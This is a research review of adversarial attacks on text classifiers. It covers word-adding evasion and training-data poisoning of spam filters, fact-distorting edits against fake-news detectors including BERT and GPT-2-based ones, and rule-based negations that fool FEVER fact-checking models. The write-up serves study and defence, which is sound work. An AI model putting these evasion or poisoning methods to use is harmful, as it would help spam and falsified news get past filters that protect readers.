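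These figures measure only how far the added words lower the score. Nobody checked whether recipients would still read an advertisement with 112 unrelated words attached, although 9 words probably wouldn't deter many of them. Later attacks on fake-news detectors put the added text in the comments below the article, which keeps the article itself uncluttered.

### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

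The maximum-entropy filter did better on ordinary mail, yet spammers needed to add only 9 words to get past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. It was easier to evade because it gave a few words very large weights. Its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, enough to move the median blocked message almost two-thirds of the way to the threshold. The strongest word in the naive Bayes filter had a weight of only −0.13, so even a spammer who knew every weight would need at least eight words to get that message through.

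The average good word had a similar weight in both filters, about −0.02, which explains why the maximum entropy filter was no easier to beat with the best passive lists. A spammer who can test the whole dictionary will find the very strong words, most of which would be missed by guessing.

Lowd and Meek tried to fix this by retraining the maximum-entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then required 60% to 100% more words. An attack that had needed 9 words would need about 14 to 18, still fewer than naive Bayes required. An even stronger penalty might have helped more, but they expected it to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

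### Retraining as a defence

Lowd and Meek considered other defences but were not enthusiastic about them. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could hide the good words in paragraphs copied from the web, or have a language model write sentences around them. The filter could also give a wrong answer now and then to confuse the attacker, but he would repeat his queries and take the most common answer.

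The only defence they found effective was to retrain the filter frequently, so that good words lose their value once spammers overuse them. To test this, they simulated a spammer who adds random words from a list of 1,000 good ones to each message until it passes, giving up after 100 words. With the First-N list, the added words reduced the amount of spam blocked by 62.5% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for maximum entropy. With the Best-N list, the reductions were 87.2% and 99.9%.

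They then split the 10,000 test messages in half. They applied the attack to the spam in one half, added that half to the training data with extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on the other half. Both filters blocked about as much of the attacked spam as they had of the original spam. The largest drop was 0.15%, and most results were slight improvements.

That is a striking recovery, but the experiment doesn't let the spammer respond to the retrained filter. The test messages contained words from the same lists as the retraining messages, so the filter had just learned to give those words less weight as signs of legitimate mail. A real spammer could run First-N again on the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek assume "(and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, and they call the experiment preliminary.

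The reported results use the extra weight on attacked messages that worked best on the test data, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. They also cover only blocked spam. If the filter learns that "Monday" is a spam word, it may block legitimate messages that mention Monday, and the published results don't show how often that happens.

### How many queries are enough

A spammer can use a good-word list on many messages, but it doesn't necessarily give the smallest change that would disguise a particular one. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer could calculate that change because he knew all the filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek ask how close a spammer can get to it using only test messages.

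The spammer has an ideal message x₀, which the filter blocks, and some other message that passes. Every word he adds or removes costs one point. Write a(x) for the number of changes that turn x₀ into x. The minimum cost is then:

MAC = smallest a(x) among all messages x that the filter accepts

MAC stands for minimal adversarial cost. The spammer wants an accepted message whose cost is at most k times the MAC, with k as close to 1 as possible. He also needs the number of queries to be polynomial in the number of words, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. Trying every combination of words would take too many queries, because each additional word doubles the number of combinations.

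If the filter's features are numbers that the attacker can change by any amount, he needs to change only the one that lowers the score most per unit of cost. He can find that feature by testing each one separately, and can get as close to the minimum cost as he likes.

Words are harder, because each one is either in the message or not, and the spammer will usually have to combine several changes. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word could ever change the filter's verdict is NP-complete, like the knapsack problem. But the spammer doesn't need to know this about every word. They also prove that he can always find a disguise that changes at most twice as many words as necessary, using a polynomial number of queries.

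The method starts with the message that passes and treats each of its differences from the ideal message as a change made to get past the filter. It undoes any change that turns out to be unnecessary, and replaces any two changes with a single new one if the message still passes. It stops when neither step is possible.

A small example shows why the method's disguise can't be more than twice as long as the shortest one that works. Suppose the spammer has to lower the score by 12 and the shortest disguise adds three words. At least one of those words must lower the score by 4 or more. Now suppose the method has stopped at a disguise of seven different words. None of the seven is unnecessary, so any six of them together lower the score by less than 12. If those six are split into three pairs, at least one pair must lower it by less than 4. The method could have replaced that pair with the word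 that lowers it by 4 or more, leaving six words, so it can't have stopped at seven. Similar reasoning rules out any other result more than twice as long as the shortest disguise.

Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of this method on the two Hotmail filters, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. The median results for two of the lists were:

| Words available to the spammer | Filter | Changes to the message | Queries |
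|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 random English words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random English words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. With the short list, the spammer needed only a few more changes and used less than a tenth as many queries. These figures exclude runs that never found a message on each side of the threshold (16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum-entropy runs). Lowd and Meek think an attacker could usually fix this by starting from different messages.

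On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek concluded that their algorithms were practical, which seems too optimistic for ordinary spam. Even 9,000 queries is a lot for disguising one message, and First-N finds a reusable list with about half as many. The proofs also assume that the filter gives consistent answers and doesn't change during the attack. Lowd and Meek leave open, among other questions, whether what the attacker learned would still be useful after the filter was retrained.

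### Attacking the training mail

Retraining a filter gives spammers another way to attack it, because they send some of the mail it learns from. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train a filter, and the filter began to treat those words as signs of spam. According to Graham-Cumming, its precision (the share of blocked messages that really are spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

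Graham-Cumming tried to make a filter miss more spam. The filter automatically learned from its own verdicts, and he sent it junk messages that each contained a single random string of eight letters. Each junk message added to the spam in the training data, so each genuine spam word appeared in a smaller share of it and lost weight. The filter's detection rate fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, but it took 341,700 junk messages to get 101 spam messages delivered. He concluded in 2006 that such attacks were real but "either impractical or defeatable".

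Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) did much more damage with about a hundred messages. They used a poisoning attack, designed to make the filter misclassify other people's legitimate mail, whereas Lowd and Meek had used evasion attacks. If enough legitimate mail goes missing, the victim may switch the filter off and see all the spam again.

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. They assume that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on incoming mail and correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam. The attack depends on that correct label, because each message contains a huge list of ordinary words, all of which the filter then learns to associate with spam.

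The attacker controlled about 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages. When those messages contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary did less harm because it lacks the slang and misspellings that people use in real messages.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because it counts messages, and the attacker's messages were very long. When the attacker controlled 2% of the messages, those messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original collection. An operator who checked message length would notice. Nelson and colleagues say that attackers could adapt to such checks, but they didn't test this.

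Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which needs fewer words because it tries to block one particular message. For example, a company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam full of a competitor's name, products and employees, so that the filter blocks the competitor's offer. They added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and tried to block 20 legitimate messages, each in a separate run. If the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of that message 60% of the time.

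One defence measured the effect of each new message before the filter learned from it, by training small filters with and without the message and comparing their errors on 50 others. This identified every dictionary attack in a preliminary test and raised no false alarms on 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack, because a message aimed at one future email may have no visible effect on the mail already in the collection. Another defence adjusted the filter's thresholds after each round of training. It kept legitimate mail from being labelled spam, but left almost all the actual spam labelled "unsure".

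There was little sign that spammers were using these attacks. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, said he hadn't seen spammers use them. He also called the work very similar to the report he had written with Stern and Shepherd four years earlier.

### When the field began

In *Wild Patterns* (2018), Biggio and Roli trace adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, to Dalvi and colleagues' work in 2004 and the two papers by Lowd and Meek. They credit this work with the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They also point to a 2007 workshop on the subject at a major machine-learning conference. They call it a misconception to date the field from 2014, as many researchers do. That year, Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention by showing that neural networks misidentify images after changes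 too small for people to see.

Biggio and Roli have a stake in this, because their group developed a similar attack on neural networks independently of Szegedy and colleagues. But the chronology supports them. By 2008 researchers had published query attacks, surrogate word lists, poisoning and retraining on attacked examples, all of which reappear in later work on neural networks. There is less evidence for Biggio and Roli's claim that the early attacks left spam messages readable, since neither Dalvi and colleagues nor Lowd and Meek report checking this with readers.

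Biggio and Roli also describe how some researchers mistakenly thought that nonlinear classifiers, in which the effect of one feature depends on others, would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack succeeded in only 0.025% of cases. Biggio's group then designed an attack that follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. In Biggio and Roli's view, the first attack failed because it was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure revealed little about how secure the detector was.

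## 2019: Hand-edited news articles against a fake-news detector

The spammers in the early studies started with a message that the filter blocked and edited it until it passed. A writer of fake news can also start with a true article that a detector already accepts, and edit it until it is false. Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, tried this by hand on Fakebox, a ready-made detector. (NLP stands for natural language processing, the automatic analysis of text.)

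### Why detectors judged writing style

Fake-news detection became a busy research field in 2015. Fact-checking programs need reliable information about an event, but fake news often spreads before much of that information exists. Data on who shares an article also takes time to build up. The article's text is available immediately, and early results suggested that it contained useful clues.

Horne and Adali found that false articles tended to be shorter and more repetitive than real ones, with more adverbs and fewer quotes, technical words and nouns. According to Science News' *People are bad at spotting fake news. Can computer programs do better?*, their program used four such features and sorted articles correctly 71% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The Next Web's *This fake news detection algorithm outperforms humans* (2018) describes how researchers at the universities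 of Michigan and Amsterdam crowdsourced hundreds of invented articles and trained a program to find linguistic cues in them. A program trained this way learns how people write when asked to make up a story, which isn't necessarily how a practised propagandist writes.

There was already some evidence against relying on style. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) studied 1,627 articles from nine political publishers, all fact-checked by BuzzFeed journalists. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of the target articles that the program finds) and equals 1 for a perfect program. Style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream news fairly well, with an F1 of 0.78, but the F1 was only 0.46 for detecting fake news. Of the 299 fake articles, 97% came from hyperpartisan publishers, so flagging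 partisan style might catch many of the fakes, along with many accurate partisan articles. Potthast and colleagues suggested using style only to pre-screen articles.

### Fakebox before any attack

Fakebox checks an article's title for clickbait, its domain name against a list of known sites, and its text. Veritone's documentation says the text check looks at whether the article is "written like real news", and suggests using Fakebox to give human moderators a head start. A score of 60 to 100 means "impartial", 0 to 40 means "biased", and anything in between is "unsure". Edell, who trained the detector, had reported an accuracy above 95%. The training data is hard to check because Veritone's *Build your own fake news detector using machine learning* says only that the data reflected a "common sense classification of news articles".

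Zhou and colleagues first ran Fakebox on 6,335 unedited articles from a public collection by George McIntire, after comparing the articles with reputable sources to make sure that the labels were reasonable:

| | Impartial | Biased | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 1,159 | 1,477 | 535 |
| Fake articles | 537 | 2,184 | 443 |

Fakebox classified 52.77% of the articles correctly and 31.79% incorrectly, and labeled the other 15.44% unsure. Half the collection is fake, so labeling every article biased would have been nearly as accurate. Without the unsure cases, accuracy rises to 62.40%. The main problem was false positives, as Fakebox labeled more real articles biased than impartial. Only about 60% of the articles it labeled biased were fake.

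Several things could explain the gap between this result and Edell's 95%. McIntire's collection has no web addresses, so the domain check had no input. Style-based detectors also tend to do worse on publishers that were missing from their training data. Finally, "biased" and "fake" mean different things. An accurate but one-sided article counts as real in the collection, though "biased" is arguably the right label for it. Some of the 1,477 errors may therefore come from this mismatch between labels.

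Zhou and colleagues noticed words such as "anti", "prison", "terror", "Islamism" and "Trump" in the real articles that Fakebox misclassified, and concluded that the detector gave sensitive topics too much weight. They may be right, but these words are common in political news, and the paper doesn't show how often they occur in the real articles that Fakebox accepted. Many of the misclassified articles also lacked a journalistic style and probably came from amateurs. Misclassifying such articles would be a serious weakness on platforms such as Twitter or China's Toutiao, where users write much of the news.

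### Three ways to falsify a true article

For the attacks, Zhou and colleagues took real articles that Fakebox had labelled impartial and edited them by hand. They give these examples of the edits:

| Edit | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Fact distortion | 12 people were injured in the shooting. | 24 people were killed in the shooting. |
| Subject-object exchange | A gangster was shot by the police. | A policeman was shot by the gangster. |
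| Cause confounding | A condom policy dates from 1992. Separately, the Boy Scouts decide to accept gay and lesbian people. | Admitting gays, lesbians and girls to the Boy Scouts led to the condom policy. |

Cause confounding can also mean cutting a story so that only the parts that suit the attacker remain.

One fact-distorting edit replaced every "Walmart" with "Apple" in the text of an article titled "Is the GOP losing Walmart?" The detector's score for the article fell by only 0.0073 on a scale from 0 to 1. An edit this small could do real damage, for example by blaming one company for another's data breach.

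Exchanging subject and object didn't change the score at all, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the word frequencies staying the same. A naive Bayes spam filter, which ignores word order, would behave the same way. The exact match suggests that this detector ignores word order too, since almost any detector that used it would have produced a slightly different score.

For cause confounding, they mixed the text of two unrelated articles. One was about Walmart and scored 0.7151, and the other was about local politics in Cleveland and scored 0.7652. The mixture scored 0.8585, higher than either. When they mixed an impartial article with a biased one, the score fell between the two originals.

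Both results would make sense if Fakebox combines evidence roughly as naive Bayes does. If the scores 0.7151 and 0.7652 are read as probabilities, they correspond to odds of about 2.5 to 1 and 3.3 to 1. Starting from even odds, naive Bayes would multiply these to get about 8.2 to 1, a probability of 0.89, not far from the observed score. This is only a guess, because Fakebox's design isn't public.

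### How much the edits prove

These edits change the meaning, so an unchanged label is an error. The study shows that Fakebox is insensitive to facts, but not that an attacker could disguise a fake article that Fakebox had flagged.

The insensitivity is hardly surprising, because nothing in the sentence "24 people were killed in the shooting" shows that it is false. A human reader with no other information would probably believe it too. Any detector that uses only the text has the same limit, unless it learned about the event from its training data.

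The mixed article is weaker evidence because two true reports joined together contain no false statement unless the mixture implies a connection between them. The paper doesn't print the text, so readers can't check whether it does. A sentence claiming that one event caused the other, as in the Boy Scouts example, would have been a better test, but the paper gives no score for one.

Zhou and colleagues also give no overall success rate. They write that Fakebox has low accuracy on the edited articles and that their attack "subverts the model significantly", but they don't say how many articles they edited or how many of those Fakebox still called impartial. They say that tampering with other articles didn't lower the scores by much, which is plausible, since changing a name barely affects an article's style. It remains unclear how many facts an attacker could change before the label flipped.

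Fakebox was also inaccurate on unedited articles. It accepted only 37% of the real ones, so the attacker had to choose carefully which articles to edit, and it passed 17% of the fake ones. Results from such an inaccurate detector are weak evidence about better ones, but the paper's title makes a claim about detection by language analysis in general.

### A crowdsourced record of events

Zhou and colleagues propose combining style analysis with a knowledge graph, a database that stores entities and the relations between them. For the shooting example, the graph would contain "police", "gangster" and a link showing who shot whom, with a time and place. A program would extract the same details from each new article and compare them with the graph. If the article reversed the roles, the program would find the conflict.

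Journalists and bystanders would supply the facts by filling in a simple form with fields for subject, action, object, time and location. The idea is that local people hear about events sooner than professional fact-checkers and far outnumber them.

Zhou and colleagues point out that attackers could edit the graph too, switching from evasion to poisoning by adding false entries that would become "accomplices" of the fake article. They call the proposal a "straw man solution", leave building the interface to future work, and admit that they have no precise definition of a fact. Breaking news would be another problem, because an entry could be missing either because the report is false or because the graph hasn't been updated yet.

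Later researchers have pursued parts of this idea. *Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference* (2025) presents the MANICOD system, along with test claims that three team members altered by hand. They exaggerated numbers and swapped the names of countries or presidents, much as in fact distortion. In *FactGuard*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to extract the events from an article so that its style has less influence on the verdict, and they report better accuracy and robustness on two datasets. But extracting the claim that 24 people died doesn't by itself reveal that the true report was of 12 injured.

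### Style and authorship

*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports a more systematic test of whether style can reveal falsehood. Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to identify an author. The test used the detector from Grover, a language model built to write and recognise machine-generated news. Unlike Fakebox, this detector was trained on examples of each attack.

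In one experiment, researchers inverted a few statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or deleting "not" and "no". They used GPT-2, a small language model, to find where an added negation would sound most natural, and kept the number of negations in each article the same. In an article about Betsy DeVos's confirmation hearing, for example, the claim that she did not know the difference between two education terms became a claim that she did. The detector's accuracy was 53% with two changes per article, barely better than guessing, and rose to only 65% with six or ten changes.

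In the other experiment, Grover answered questions about CNN articles, and annotators marked each answer true or false. The detector had to distinguish articles with a true answer added from articles with a false one added. It was 71% accurate, partly because the false answers were longer. A program that used only length reached 56%, and the detector's accuracy on short false answers was 62%.

The same detector distinguished articles written entirely by humans from articles with a single machine-written sentence at the end 95% of the time. It evidently picked up small differences in style, but those differences didn't depend on whether the added sentence was true.

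Schuster and colleagues also tested people on about 100 examples from each experiment. On the CNN articles, a volunteer who saw only the text had an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. Another volunteer, who could look things up, reached 0.84. The difference is consistent with outside information being what the detector lacks, but each condition had only one volunteer.

The negation test is also flawed. People missed many of the altered articles, and when the researchers examined the missed ones, they found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them. Some of the "fake" articles were therefore probably still true, which makes the 53% result look slightly worse than it is.

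Schuster and colleagues limit their conclusion to text that a machine has written or edited. They accept earlier findings that people's style changes when they lie, but argue that a language model writes in the same style whether its output is true or false. However, the *New York Times* experiment also applies to human editors, because a person who deletes two negations from a professional article leaves its style intact, however they write themselves.

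### Edits that matter and edits that don't

Bhat, a co-author of the Fakebox paper, turned its hand-made edits into automatic ones. Bhat and Parthasarathy (2020), in *How Effectively Can Machines Defend Against Machine-Generated Fake News?*, tested Fakebox, Grover's detector and a detector for text from GPT-2. For each type of edit, they used 2,000 articles that all the detectors had classified correctly. The table shows how often Grover and the GPT-2 detector labelled the edited real articles fake, depending on the share of sentences changed:

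| Edit | Grover, 25% changed | Grover, all changed | GPT-2 detector, 25% changed | GPT-2 detector, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words replaced with antonyms | 0% | 0% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Source and target exchanged | 3.8% | 18.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Names replaced | 2.0% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 67.8% |
| Numbers altered | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The detectors almost never reacted, even when an article about Donald Trump contained "67497 instances" of possible obstruction of justice instead of 10. The one high figure, 67.8% for replaced names, probably has little to do with facts. Bhat and Parthasarathy suggest that the GPT-2 detector was not trained on real articles containing the new names.

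Grover did much better when sentences from fake articles were mixed in, catching 83.1% of articles in which these made up three quarters of the sentences. But the added sentences were machine-written, so Grover was again classifying articles by who wrote them.

They also edited machine-written fake articles without changing the meaning, by splitting long sentences, reformatting paragraphs and changing contractions. At the lowest level of editing, Grover's accuracy fell from 100% to 23%, and the GPT-2 detector's fell to 18%. Changes to punctuation and sentence length altered the detectors' classifications, but edits that made a true article false did not.

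This result counts more against using such programs to judge truth than against the programs themselves, which were trained to tell human from machine writing. A human article with altered numbers is still mostly human writing. Fakebox would have been a fairer target, but the paper doesn't give figures for it. Bhat and Parthasarathy say only that its accuracy was very low for every edit, and that they couldn't analyse why because its details aren't public.

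Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, avoided this mismatch by training their own classifiers on real and fake political news. They trained BERT, a language model, separately on politicians' statements from LIAR and on news articles from the data-science site Kaggle. For one test, a script negated sentences. For another, they selected by hand true statements that would become false if the politician were swapped, then replaced Democrats with random Republicans and vice versa. For example, they replaced John Kerry with Sarah Sanders in "John Kerry rejects suggestions of U.S. involvement in Turkey coup."

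A classifier that based its labels on the facts should have changed them nearly every time. After negation, the LIAR classifier changed 15.5% of its labels and the Kaggle classifier 0.3%. After the name swaps, the figures were 20.0% and 4.0%.

The Kaggle figures are more useful than the LIAR figures. The Kaggle classifier was 98.8% accurate on unedited articles, so it wasn't a weak program like Fakebox, yet its label almost never changed when an article was edited to claim the opposite. The LIAR classifier was right only 57.5% of the time before any edits, so many of its changed labels may have been due to chance. The negation script was also unreliable, and Flores and Hao only assume that it changed the meaning enough to matter.

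They also removed charged adverbs such as "totally" and "absolutely", which they thought might be more common in fake news. This changed less than 1% of the labels, as they expected of a good classifier, since the meaning stays the same. Rare names influenced the Kaggle classifier much more. "Gore" and "Marco" were among its most extreme words, while "Trump" and "Obama" were close to neutral, probably because all kinds of publications mention them. So a detector can be insensitive to facts without relying on the sensational tone that people associate with fake news.

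### Tests from 2025 and 2026

How much a detector relies on style depends partly on its training data. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on data in which style largely matched the correct label, then reversed the pattern in the test data. On a collection of true and distorted factual statements, the accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, fell from 97.8% to 14.1%. The model was given no source to check the statements against, so even the 97.8% probably came from traces of how the false statements were made. Across all 16 collections, DeBERTa's accuracy fell on eight, stayed the same on five and rose on three.

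Large language models have an advantage over these classifiers because they retain many facts from their training. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 6,798 machine-written fake articles. One group of articles makes small changes to the details of true claims, which closely resembles fact distortion. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, labelled fewer than 2% of these articles fake. Gemini 3 Flash, with moderate reasoning, detected 66% and 61% of them in two versions of the test. It detected about 95% of stories built around a completely false claim.

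That is a large improvement, so the 2019 results are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the test contains no real articles, so a model that labeled everything fake would score 100%. The claims also came from the fact-checking site Snopes, and a model's training data may have included information about them, which it would not for breaking news.

Tone still influences many detectors. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) found that detectors were more likely to classify neutral articles as real. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) found that sensational rewrites made language models' confidence much less reliable, while neutral rewrites had little effect.

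Some models also still mistake real news for fake. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four language models on real articles from a celebrity-news dataset. GPT-5.2 misclassified 20.9% of the entertainment stories as fake, compared with 12.1% of the hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a similar gap, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no clear difference between the two categories.

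Style doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Lai had 50 entertainment stories rewritten as hard news, DeepSeek's error rate stayed at 10% and GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. With so few articles, the rise could be partly noise, especially as DeepSeek changed its answer on 94 of 249 earlier errors when Lai asked again. The models' explanations suggest another cause. In 35 of the 85 errors Lai examined, the model treated claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify. A more serious style wouldn't help with that, because the text would still contain no way to check the claim.

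## 2019: Rule-based rewriting of claims against fact-checking systems

Unlike Fakebox, a fact-checking system has a source to compare the text with, so it may detect that a claim no longer matches the evidence after someone swaps a name or reverses a statement. In 2019, researchers used FEVER, a dataset of short claims matched with Wikipedia sentences, to test whether systems make this comparison or have mostly learned how people word false claims.

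### How people wrote the claims

Fifty annotators produced the 185,445 claims in the *FEVER* dataset (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Each annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims that each contained one fact. The annotators then altered those claims by rephrasing or negating them, making them more specific or more general, or replacing part of them with something similar or different. The guidelines give "Obama has never been to the UK before" as a negation of "Barack Obama toured the UK."

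In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not". Thorne and colleagues changed the interface to highlight altered claims that contained "not", to discourage this. But annotators who avoid "not" still need another way to negate a claim, and may reuse the same few wordings.

In a separate labelling step, annotators saw the claim and the page, but not the sentence behind the claim, and picked out sentences that supported or refuted it. They were told to be cautious. For example, a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer doesn't refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can have two citizenships, so the correct label is "not enough information". When the researchers checked 227 claims themselves, they found only four wrong labels.

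### The FEVER score

A system under test receives only the claim. It has to find the relevant sentences in Wikipedia and then choose one of the three labels. The FEVER score gives credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if the system also returns at least one complete set of evidence:

FEVER score = claims with the right label and complete evidence ÷ all claims

About 17% of claims need more than one sentence of evidence. To support the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a system needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another about the county's population. If it returns only one of them, it gets no credit, even if its label is right.

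Claims labelled "not enough information" need no evidence, so a system that always gives this answer scores 33.3% on a test set split equally among the three labels.

The FEVER dataset's baseline system scored 31.87%, or 50.91% if only the label counts. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, report that 23 teams tried to beat this in a 2018 contest. The top four were UNC (64.21%), UCL (62.52%), Athene (61.58%) and Papelo (57.36%). Most systems found pages, then selected sentences, then predicted the label. UNC ranked pages partly by how often people viewed them. This suited the dataset, whose claims came from popular pages, but would help less with claims about obscure people.

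### How much the claim gives away

A system without evidence should do little better than guessing, except on claims that common knowledge settles. To test this, Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained the language model BERT on the claims alone in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019). It labelled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The UNC system, which could search all of Wikipedia, reached 69.7%.

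The small gap understates how much the evidence helps, because UNC's system had to find its own evidence and sometimes failed. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) gave BERT the annotators' evidence, and it reached 86.9%. By that measure, the claim alone improves on guessing by about 28 points, and the evidence adds another 25.

To find out what gave the answer away, Schuster and colleagues ranked two-word phrases by a measure called local mutual information:

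LMI = frequency of the phrase with the label × log(label's share among uses of the phrase ÷ label's share overall)

Multiplying by frequency keeps rare phrases from ranking highest. Suppose a fifth of all phrases come from refuted claims. A phrase with 1,000 uses, 800 of them in refuted claims, scores 800 × log₂(4), or 1,600, before dividing by the total number of phrases. A phrase with three uses, all in refuted claims, scores only 3 × log₂(5), or about 7.

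Several of the top phrases for "refuted" were:

| Phrase | Share refuted, training claims | Share refuted, development claims |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 86% | 82% |

Only about a fifth of the training claims are refuted, compared with a third of the development claims, which researchers hold back for testing. Apart from "did not", these are phrases that an annotator discouraged from writing "not" might use instead.

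BERT's training on Wikipedia could also explain some of its correct answers. But a simpler classifier that started with random word representations still reached 54.1%, so general knowledge probably isn't the main explanation.

### A test that removes the clues

Schuster and colleagues then built a test set in which the wording of the claim can't help. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair that states contrary facts, and combined the two. For the television network Telemundo, this gives:

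| | Real evidence: Spanish-language | Invented evidence: English-language |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: English-language | Refuted | Supported |
| Claim: Spanish-language | Supported | Refuted |

Each claim now appears once with each label, so a system that looks only at the claim gets exactly half of the set right. Two people checked 285 of the 956 pairs and agreed with the labels 94% of the time.

The accuracy of UNC's verdict model fell from 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. The annotators' phrasing may not explain the whole drop, because much of the evidence in the new pairs is false. A model that learned from Wikipedia that Telemundo broadcasts in Spanish might rely on that fact even when the invented sentence contradicts it, which would still be a failure to follow the evidence.

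The size of the drop also varies between studies. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), BERT scored 55.1% on the symmetric test, while Thorne and Vlachos measured 74.8% on test data from an enlarged version of it.

One remedy is to give more weight in training to the exceptions, such as claims that contain "did not" but aren't refuted. Schuster and colleagues found that this raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs by only 3.3 points, to 61.6%, and lowered it on ordinary claims by 1.6 points. Thorne and Vlachos instead gave BERT extra training on about 700 symmetric pairs. Accuracy on the symmetric test rose to 87.1%, but on ordinary FEVER claims it fell from 86.9% to 78.8%, partly because the extra pairs contain no "not enough information" cases. When they penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most for the original task, accuracy was 85.1% on the symmetric test and 82.2%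 on ordinary claims. So most of the dependence on phrasing can be removed, but with some loss of accuracy on ordinary claims, much as Lowd and Meek expected when they considered limiting the weights of their spam filter.

### Turning frequent phrases into rules

A few months before Schuster and colleagues published their measurements, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) acted on the same suspicion in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, written as a sample entry for a second FEVER contest, in which some teams would attack other teams' systems. They counted two-word phrases in the training claims and found that "is a", "an American", "was born", "directed by" and "starred in" were among the most frequent. They then wrote 65 rules, each of which finds a common sentence pattern and moves its parts into a new sentence.

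One claim in the dataset attributes the film *Bullitt* to the wrong director. According to the evidence, Peter Yates directed it and Phillip D'Antoni produced it. The rules rewrite the claim as follows:

| Type of rule | Number of rules | Claim | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | | Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni. | Refuted |
| Label-preserving | 23 | There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt. | Refuted |
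| Simple negation | 19 | Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni. | Supported |
| Complex negation | 23 | There is a movie called Bullitt which wasn't directed by Phillip D'Antoni. | Supported |

The last row applies the paper's template for claims of the form "X was directed by Y". A complex negation rearranges the sentence and reverses its meaning.

Unlike the label-preserving rules, the negations change a claim's meaning. They also exploit the annotators' habit of using negative wording in refuted claims. A classifier that has learned to associate negative wording with "refuted" will get the negated *Bullitt* claim wrong, because it is negative and true.

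The method takes little work because the evidence stays the same, so nobody has to search Wikipedia again, and because the rule determines the new label.

However, reversing the label can give the wrong result. One negation turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born". If the original claim gave the right birthplace, the new claim is false and the reversed label is correct. If the original gave the wrong birthplace, the new claim is still false, because the person was born somewhere, but the reversed label would be "supported". The paper mentions no exception for such cases.

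### Losses across six systems

Thorne and Vlachos applied the rules to 9,999 development claims. The patterns matched 2,708 of them and produced 29,495 new claims, about 11 for each match. After randomly discarding some new claims to balance the three labels, Thorne and Vlachos ran the rest through the top four systems from the 2018 contest and two baselines. Both baselines use a simple keyword search, but one predicts the verdict with a neural network called DA and the other with one called ESIM.

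| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points | FEVER score before | FEVER score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, DA | 50.50% | 39.18% | 11.32 | 26.88% | 18.67% |
| Baseline, ESIM | 51.30% | 39.89% | 11.41 | 33.17% | 21.62% |
| Papelo | 74.75% | 55.73% | 19.02 | 72.70% | 54.43% |
| UNC | 71.23% | 49.18% | 22.05 | 67.96% | 46.26% |
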